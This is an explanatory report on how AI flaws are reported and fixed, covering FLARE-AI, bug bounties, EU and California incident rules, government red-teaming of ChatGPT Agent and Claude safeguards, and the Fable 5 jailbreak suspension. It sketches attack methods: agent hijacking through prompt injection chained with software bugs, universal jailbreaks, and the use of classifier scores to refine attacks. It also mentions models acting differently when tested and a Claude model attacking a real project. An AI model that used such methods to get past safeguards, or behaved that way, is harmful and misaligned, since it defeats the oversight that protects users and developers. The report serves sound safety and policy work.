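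Limits enforced by ordinary software are easier to test than a model's judgement. If an assistant has no tool for sending e-mail, testers can establish that it can't send one without trying thousands of prompts, though they still need to check that data can't leave by another route. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's code-running tool blocked outgoing network traffic, but Cato's researchers got data out through it. That failure was a conventional bug in a barrier, which engineers can find and correct without changing how the model interprets text.

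## A shared system for reporting AI flaws

Researchers outside Microsoft found all six of the known Copilot flaws, and complaints from users led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose system. Outsiders include doctors, teachers and speakers of languages that nobody on the safety team knows, and most of them have no reason to play down a problem. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds that many flaws become visible only after millions of people use a model. But only the developer, or sometimes the deployer, can correct a flaw, and many reports never reach them.

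### What stops a report

A company's terms of use may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, which researchers often need to test a model properly. Those who go ahead risk a lawsuit or losing their account.

It can also be hard to find out where to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. Of these, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, perhaps because many were young and more concerned with growth. Only 48 mentioned AI in their reporting policies. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, told Stanford HAI that people tend either to e-mail the developer and hear nothing more, or to shame it on social media.

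Systems with similar training data or designs often have the same flaw, so one report may concern many companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations. Most researchers will presumably contact only one company.

### Why developers accept only some reports

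Many developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. The table shows how often policies that discuss AI accept various kinds of report, according to Piao and colleagues.

| Subject of the report | In scope |
| --- | --- |
| Breach of a conventional security goal, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
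| Jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) | 27% |
| Made-up facts | 17% |

Developers have some good reasons to be selective. One, which Piao and colleagues quote in their title, is that the risk of abuse often comes with a product's features. A model that can write a convincing letter from a bank can also write one for a fraudster, and no patch will remove only the second ability. Another reason is that made-up facts are so common that anyone could collect hundreds of examples and ask for payment.

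In March 2026, OpenAI started a separate bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), the bounty covers text that hijacks an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on specific dangers such as biological risks. The 50% rule makes reports easier to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks, which can still be dangerous if an attacker repeats them.

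These are reasonable grounds for not paying for a report, but a company can still accept one, and some take complaints about content through a separate feedback form. The gap matters because the policies concentrate on technical attacks, while most AI incidents that become public concern harmful or misleading content. Piao and colleagues found this mismatch when they compared the policies with 320 incidents.

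### The proposals of March 2025

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise proposals they made with 32 co-authors in March 2025. Everyone who finds a flaw would fill in a standard report, giving the system, the time, the policy the flaw violates and the steps to reproduce it. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also include how often it occurs. In return for legal protection, researchers would follow rules of engagement, such as not harming users and respecting their privacy.

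Developers would offer researchers a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against them unless there was evidence that they had broken the rules. Stanford HAI adds that it should also protect researchers from punitive account bans. Each developer would run a disclosure programme that does more than an ordinary e-mail address can. It would accept anonymous reports, cover safety as well as security, and let reporters talk to the engineers trying to reproduce the flaw.

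A proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that many models share. It would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers and government agencies, and decide how long to wait before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long done similar work for conventional software.

### The survey behind FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this system. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight shared reports with other organisations. The table shows how much the forms differed in length.

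| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, which records attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

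Some of these forms feed public databases, which let people look for patterns across companies. The AI Incident Database collects cases that have appeared in the news, and Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from it through the end of 2024. The database is a useful record of harm, but it will miss most flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts reports of failures from users.

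Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

### One report from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot sometimes says tablespoons instead of teaspoons when parents ask about a child's medicine, which triples the dose. Two other companies' chatbots make the same mistake.

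FLARE-AI's form starts with three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone use it with bad intent? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? The pharmacist answers no to all three, so the software classifies the case as a hazard and leaves out the questions about attackers. If a child had already taken the wrong dose, the pharmacist would get the incident version of the form.

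Next come the models, their versions and how the pharmacist reached them, with an "unknown" option for anyone who isn't sure. Engineers need these details to find the cause:

- If the mistake appears in the company's app but not through its API, the likeliest cause is something in the app, such as its system prompt.
- If only an older version makes the mistake, the developer may already have corrected it, and some customers may just need to switch to the new one.
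- If the pharmacist was using a pharmacy chain's own chatbot, the chain's instructions to the model could be at fault, and the chain needs the report as well as the developer.

The access route mattered for Claude's routing bug, which was far rarer on Amazon Bedrock than on Anthropic's own platform. An engineer who used Bedrock to try to reproduce a problem that a customer had reported would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

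The pharmacist then describes the mistake and how to reproduce it. Suppose the first chatbot got the dose wrong in 6 of 40 attempts, or 15%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. An engineer who tried the question only once would probably get a correct answer and might close the case. If the engineer knew the rate, they could ask 20 times and, if the true rate is 15%, have a 96% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

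Harm to an individual and harm to society are rated separately. Academic researchers had pointed out that a problem like sycophancy can look minor for one person but be severe across millions. Finally, the software suggests recipients, in this case the three developers and perhaps an incident database, and the pharmacist decides which to include. The report is a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy by default.

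### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI was still a demo when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a report file and a list of places to send it.

CERT/CC has made one of the clearest commitments. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports to the centre's platform for software vulnerabilities. Specialists there review each report, contact the affected companies if necessary, and can issue a CVE identifier. This comes close to the coordination centre proposed in 2025, at least for security. It is less clear who would coordinate a report about wrong doses, which involves no attacker.

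OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the system, but that is a much smaller commitment than accepting reports through it and acting on them.

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is also limited. Security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, and their difficulties led to clearer wording and the "unknown" option. But Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the system increases the number of reports or helps developers handle them faster. Most of the organisations they consulted were in North America and Europe. They also warn that large companies will find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

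### Secrecy, illegal material and weak reports

Sending one report to a dozen companies gives all of them a chance to correct a shared flaw. But more people then know about the flaw before it is fixed, and the first company to announce a fix may alert attackers to the flaw in the other companies' systems. Recipients therefore want to know whether a reporter has already published the flaw or plans to. Of the 12 forms in the survey, only Google's and CERT/CC's included a question about this.

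The need for secrecy depends on the flaw. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* promises developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines as clearly undesirable problems that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce puts most of the problems it finds in a separate category, behavioural flaws. The distinction is sensible because a public warning about the pharmacist's discovery, for example, would help parents and be of almost no use to an attacker.

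Some evidence is illegal to possess. A person who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material may commit a crime by attaching an example to a report. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, had specific guidance on this. FLARE-AI stops the ordinary report at the first stage and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety specialists had suggested accepting a second report without prompts or images, so that others would still learn which model had failed.

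Making reports easier to send also makes weak ones easier to send. Apple limited how many reports researchers could submit because it had received a flood of poor ones written with AI, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. The Italian start-up Bynario then found a serious flaw in macOS using ChatGPT, but couldn't report it because of the limit. Apple later contacted the company.

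FLARE-AI could make this problem worse, because each weak report may go to many organisations. If each report takes 20 minutes to check, 1,000 reports would take one recipient about 330 hours, and twelve recipients 4,000 hours in total. A coordinator that checks each report once before passing it on would save most of that time, but reporters would then depend on the coordinator's speed and judgement.

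### Reports required by law

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The amended Act, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

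California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted in 2025, it requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU deadlines in the table come from the European Commission's official text of *Article 73*.

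| Event | Latest time to report |
| --- | --- |
| EU: most serious incidents | 15 days |
| EU: a death | 10 days |
| EU: disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| California: critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California: incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU rule has had little practical effect so far. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

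Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 since August 2025. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Legally required and voluntary reports cover largely different problems. The pharmacist's discovery is a flaw but not yet an incident, so neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would require anyone to report it. They probably would not have required reports of GPT-4o's flattery or Claude's server bugs either. Some companies disclose more than the law requires. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports that OpenAI introduced its own framework in September 2026 and disclosed six more incidents.

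Article 73 goes further than voluntary reporting by requiring the provider to investigate the incident and take corrective action. The provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could be awkward for a company that wants to change a model within hours, but without such a rule the faulty version might be gone before anyone else could examine it.

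Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires a company to publish how it resolved an incident. The AI Office must publish its formal decisions when it finds a breach or accepts binding commitments, but most reports will presumably never lead to such a decision. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Developers who receive voluntary reports also have no general duty to publish anything, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they do. A bill in the United States would have NIST write reporting standards and maintain a central database of flaws, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*.

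## Government testers and developers: ChatGPT Agent and Claude's safeguards

Most outside researchers test AI systems without the developer's help and have no assurance that the developer will read their reports. In 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic shared confidential details of their safeguards with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The two government bodies reported flaws directly to the engineers who could correct them, but could not order either company to do so.

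CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) describes its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to new models before and after their release. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, but its core work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It tests whether advanced models could help people with hacking or biological and chemical weapons.

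### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent is a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, including on websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's testers understand the system before they attacked the version that OpenAI had released. They found two new vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

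The testers initially thought that other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this belief to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI attributes it to CAISI.) The testers then combined these conventional software flaws with agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection, the technique behind EchoLeak. The combined attack bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time.

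A security specialist looking only at the software would probably have rated the flaws as minor, and an AI specialist testing only the model might have concluded that a hijacked agent couldn't do much damage. Scoring the severity of each flaw separately would presumably have missed the danger too. CAISI's team included both kinds of expert and also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

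CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak, but the comparison is a little unfair because the attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on conventional software flaws, and fixing any one of them would stop the whole attack. OpenAI didn't explain what it had changed. The agent could probably still be hijacked in other ways, since OpenAI later acknowledged that developers were unlikely ever to solve prompt injection completely.

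OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI either. A basic retest of such a reliable attack takes few attempts. If the attack still worked half the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate had fallen below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. Even that result would apply only to the same attack, not to variations on it.

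### Repeated tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. In May 2025, UK AISI began red-teaming the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. The work continued through the release of both products that summer, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

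OpenAI gave the testers:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released;
- versions of its models with some guardrails removed;
- its internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations;
- the ability to have individual protections switched off.

Testers who can switch off individual protections can find out which ones work, whereas an ordinary attacker whose request fails learns only that something blocked it. Suppose a system has two filters, and a test finds that 10% of harmful requests get past both. One filter might not be working at all while the other misses 10%, or both might work but miss the same 10%. These problems need different repairs, and testers can distinguish them only by trying each filter separately.

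UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. Some flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have caught this material, because the material would never have reached it. Testers found these flaws by examining the whole product, not just the model's answers.

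OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of testing. Universal jailbreaks that evaded all the safeguards then required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI argues that it would therefore probably notice and ban a real attacker. That's plausible, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers, so the tests don't show how quickly it acts on warnings. OpenAI also published no success rates from before and after the repairs.

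### Claude's classifiers

Anthropic gave both government bodies successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 found vulnerabilities both before and after the models' release. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases.

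The testers received versions of Claude ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with descriptions of the safeguards, the detailed content rules and a list of known vulnerabilities. They could also see the classifiers' scores. If a classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.5, an outsider can't tell a blocked request that scored 0.95 from one that scored 0.55. A tester who sees the scores knows that the second was close to getting through and can concentrate on similar requests.

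Anthropic dealt with most of its examples by patching a specific weakness or improving its filters. But one universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges in a way that the usual detection methods missed, and Anthropic decided to "fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to deal with the whole class of such attacks. A structural change has a better chance than individual patches of stopping attacks that nobody has tried yet. Microsoft had mostly closed individual routes out of Copilot, and the same team of researchers later found three more.

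The new structure's effectiveness is hard to judge because Anthropic didn't describe it in this account or publish the attack's success rate before and after the change. The testers had also recently built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

Nearly all the public evidence about these collaborations comes from the two companies, which chose what to report. Both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says the work also helps governments understand AI's risks. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for details of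 the improvements. None of the four accounts mentions a finding that a company decided not to act on, so readers can't tell whether there were any.

### NIST's report on monitoring

CAISI also studied how organisations monitor deployed systems for problems of every kind, not just those that attackers could exploit. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside specialists and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Its staff sorted excerpts from 87 papers and the participants' comments into six categories of monitoring. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The examples in the table do not come from that report.

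| Category | NIST's question | Example of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Claude puts a Thai greeting in an English answer |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | A network fault drops requests |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | GPT-4o praises a bad business idea |
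| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Copilot follows a stranger's hidden instructions |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A customer uses a model in a way that its terms forbid |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Many people become emotionally reliant on a chatbot |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's routing bug, for example, was an operational fault that engineers could see only as a loss of functionality. The papers focused relatively more on security, while the workshop participants focused more on human factors. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting how people and AI systems affect each other. This fits the GPT-4o case, where no evaluation used in the release decision measured flattery.

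Many of the gaps concern information. A developer often doesn't know how people use its model unless the deployer finds out and tells it, and the deployer can't see inside the model. Participants complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Logs may be scattered across many machines, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. One participant noted that a model is "impossible to retract" if the developer has released its weights for anyone to download.

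The most relevant gap for remediation is the lack of guidance on what to do after a monitor finds an anomaly. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a correction or a review, and asked who is responsible for remediating an incident and who has the power to act. Useful guidance would help the online shop decide what rate of wrong answers from its chatbot is too high, who must respond, and when to switch the chatbot off instead of editing its prompt.

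NIST AI 800-4 contains no such guidance. It records challenges but sets no standard, so a company cannot comply with it or violate it. It also doesn't give the number of participants who held each view, so it is a better guide to what experts worry about than to how common each problem is. Its literature review stopped at June 2025, nine months before publication, and four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it appeared.

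### What a standards body can do

A standards body can help with AI flaws in at least five ways, and CAISI and UK AISI have done some of them much more than others. The table covers their published work.

| Role | CAISI | UK AISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing terms and methods | Partly: monitoring categories and work on evaluation methods | Partly: work with CAISI on measurement |
| Convening rivals | Yes: workshops on monitoring | Worked with OpenAI and Anthropic separately |
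| Testing with privileged access | Yes | Yes |
| Retesting a repair | Yes: later versions of Claude's classifiers | Yes: OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards |
| Keeping shared records | Not for AI flaws | No public register |

Shared terms and methods would let people compare results from different companies. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, even when they only book a flight. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

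CAISI has started to work on agents, and asked companies and researchers for advice in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the replies. Google proposed benchmarks designed for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft objected that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an agent causes harm while using access it is supposed to have. An organisation may not report or investigate such a case if its rules don't count it as an incident.

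CAISI has also introduced an AI Agent Standards Initiative and is working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only the platform provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers should find it harder to train a model on such a test's questions than on those of a public benchmark.

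A neutral body can also bring together companies that would hesitate to discuss their weaknesses with a competitor. It is a more credible judge of a repair than the developer, which has an interest in declaring the flaw fixed. Testers who built the original attack are especially useful for checking repairs because they know which variations to try. CAISI also retested Claude Fable 5 in 2026, after outside researchers bypassed its safeguards.

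Shared records of flaws are the weakest area. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI has an equivalent for AI flaws. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network both asked NIST for one. It is unclear from the 2025 accounts whether CAISI warned other agent developers about the attack on ChatGPT Agent, which might have worked on their products too.

### Standards bodies and regulators

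A regulator has legal powers to demand information, set binding rules or order a correction, as the US vehicle-safety regulator does. CAISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems because the companies gave them access. NIST's publications become binding only if another body requires compliance with them, as FedRAMP does with security controls for cloud services that the government buys.

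To turn voluntary testing into a general licensing system, the US government would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress, as a legal analysis in Just Security argues. It could not do so simply by changing CAISI's instructions.

But CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, does have some powers over AI. It has a voluntary testing agreement with Anthropic, but in June 2026 its export-control bureau forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains. A developer might now hesitate to show CAISI a serious weakness for fear that another office in the department will use the information against it.

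### Early access in 2026

CAISI extended its voluntary testing on 5 May 2026 through agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can work in classified settings, and developers often give them models that have weaker safeguards or none. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft also made a similar agreement with UK AISI.

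Four weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order that gave most of the authority over a new early-access scheme to other agencies. Under White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It has three main parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
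2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

NIST has only an advisory role under the executive order, because the agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft provided for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

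The order separately directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software vulnerabilities and coordinates patches. The clearinghouse resembles the shared record that AI flaws lack, but it covers security holes in software generally and would not help with a problem like sycophancy.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It didn't release the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download.

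The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides reached an agreement about the request in September. On 30 October the government said it was withholding all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). They include the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The public therefore doesn't know which models the framework covers. It also doesn't know whether a participating developer may share its model with a foreign government, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions* and one that could directly affect UK AISI.

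Even a well-run check before release does little about flaws that appear later. Developers can change a model's abilities with further training, and the framework's test is about hacking. The Tech Policy Press article *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the government should combine any threshold for covered models with incident reporting and a way to detect significant changes after training.

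In September 2026 leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to prevent their AI from hacking other systems. The administration hasn't explained how it will check that they comply.

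### Arguments over voluntary testing

Critics of voluntary testing point out that a developer can limit or end a tester's access and has a large say in what the tester examines. The published collaborations of 2025 covered biological misuse, jailbreaks and agent security, and CAISI's agreements focus on national security. None of this work would necessarily have caught GPT-4o's flattery, Claude's server bugs or ChatGPT's weaker safeguards in long conversations.

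*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the new framework voluntary "in name only". If companies believe the government will punish those that refuse, they may comply even though the framework has none of the published rules or rights of appeal that a proper regulator would have to provide.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing, argues that developers can simply share powerful new models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. The institute fears that any administration could use licensing as a political weapon. The government's treatment of Fable 5 makes that fear easier to understand, but it also shows that the government can intervene suddenly without a licensing law.

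Speed and trust are better arguments for voluntary testing. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a business day of hearing about them, faster than most regulators could open a case. A developer will also more readily share its classifier scores and known weaknesses with a body that can't fine it. But because testers rely on such details, some failures they find would be much harder for a real attacker to reach. Tests with safeguards switched off can also be dangerous, as when a Claude model attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test in July 2026.

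CAISI has few resources for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. CAISI has no permanent legal basis, so an administration could reorganise or close it fairly easily. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader.

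The centre's trouble keeping a director also shows how hard it is to find testers who are both expert and independent. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares to lead the centre but lost the job after four days, and his successor resigned within months. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. Close ties to a company are a legitimate concern in a tester, but many of the people who understand advanced models best have worked for the companies that build them.

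Political influence is a growing concern too. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, while supporters of the move expect it to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

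The NSA's role raises a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the tests. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the government would still make the final decisions.

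Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on a jailbreak could help attackers. But CAISI could safely publish when it reported each flaw, when the developer fixed it, and whether the original attack still worked in a retest. Instead, by August 2026 it had stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

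## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

CAISI's unpublished work includes its tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that went off the market in June 2026, three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get cybersecurity help that the model's safeguards were supposed to block, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic added a filter, the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Nobody disputes that the bypass worked, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much it mattered and had no accepted way to measure that. AI developers have since drafted two scales for rating jailbreaks.

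### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in its Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems. Because Fable 5 was for the general public, Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards the company had ever used.

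The Amazon researchers got past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains that the government learnt of their report and imposed export controls, which restrict who can receive or use a technology. The order barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from both models.

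Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
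| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government attached conditions to Fable 5's return. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The commerce department reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Neither side published a standard that the repaired safeguards had to meet, so outsiders can't tell what convinced the government that the flaw was fixed, or what would lead it to reverse its decision.

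### What Fable 5 was supposed to block

Cybersecurity is a difficult subject for safeguards because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Both have to find the weak points in software, whether to repair them or to break in. Anthropic therefore trains its safety classifiers to distinguish four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
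| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power station | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
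| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some false positives |

Anthropic calls the precautionary blocking in the third and fourth rows a safety margin. Suppose a web developer asks Fable 5 to check a login page for weaknesses. The request is probably innocent, but a classifier can't rule out misuse, so with a wide margin it blocks the request. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but preferred it to keeping the model's other abilities from the public.

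With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will reach only the harmless requests in the margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives access to one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of it. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June to be minor. But outsiders can find more minor jailbreaks when a developer blocks more harmless requests, so the number of reported jailbreaks is a poor measure of how safe a model is.

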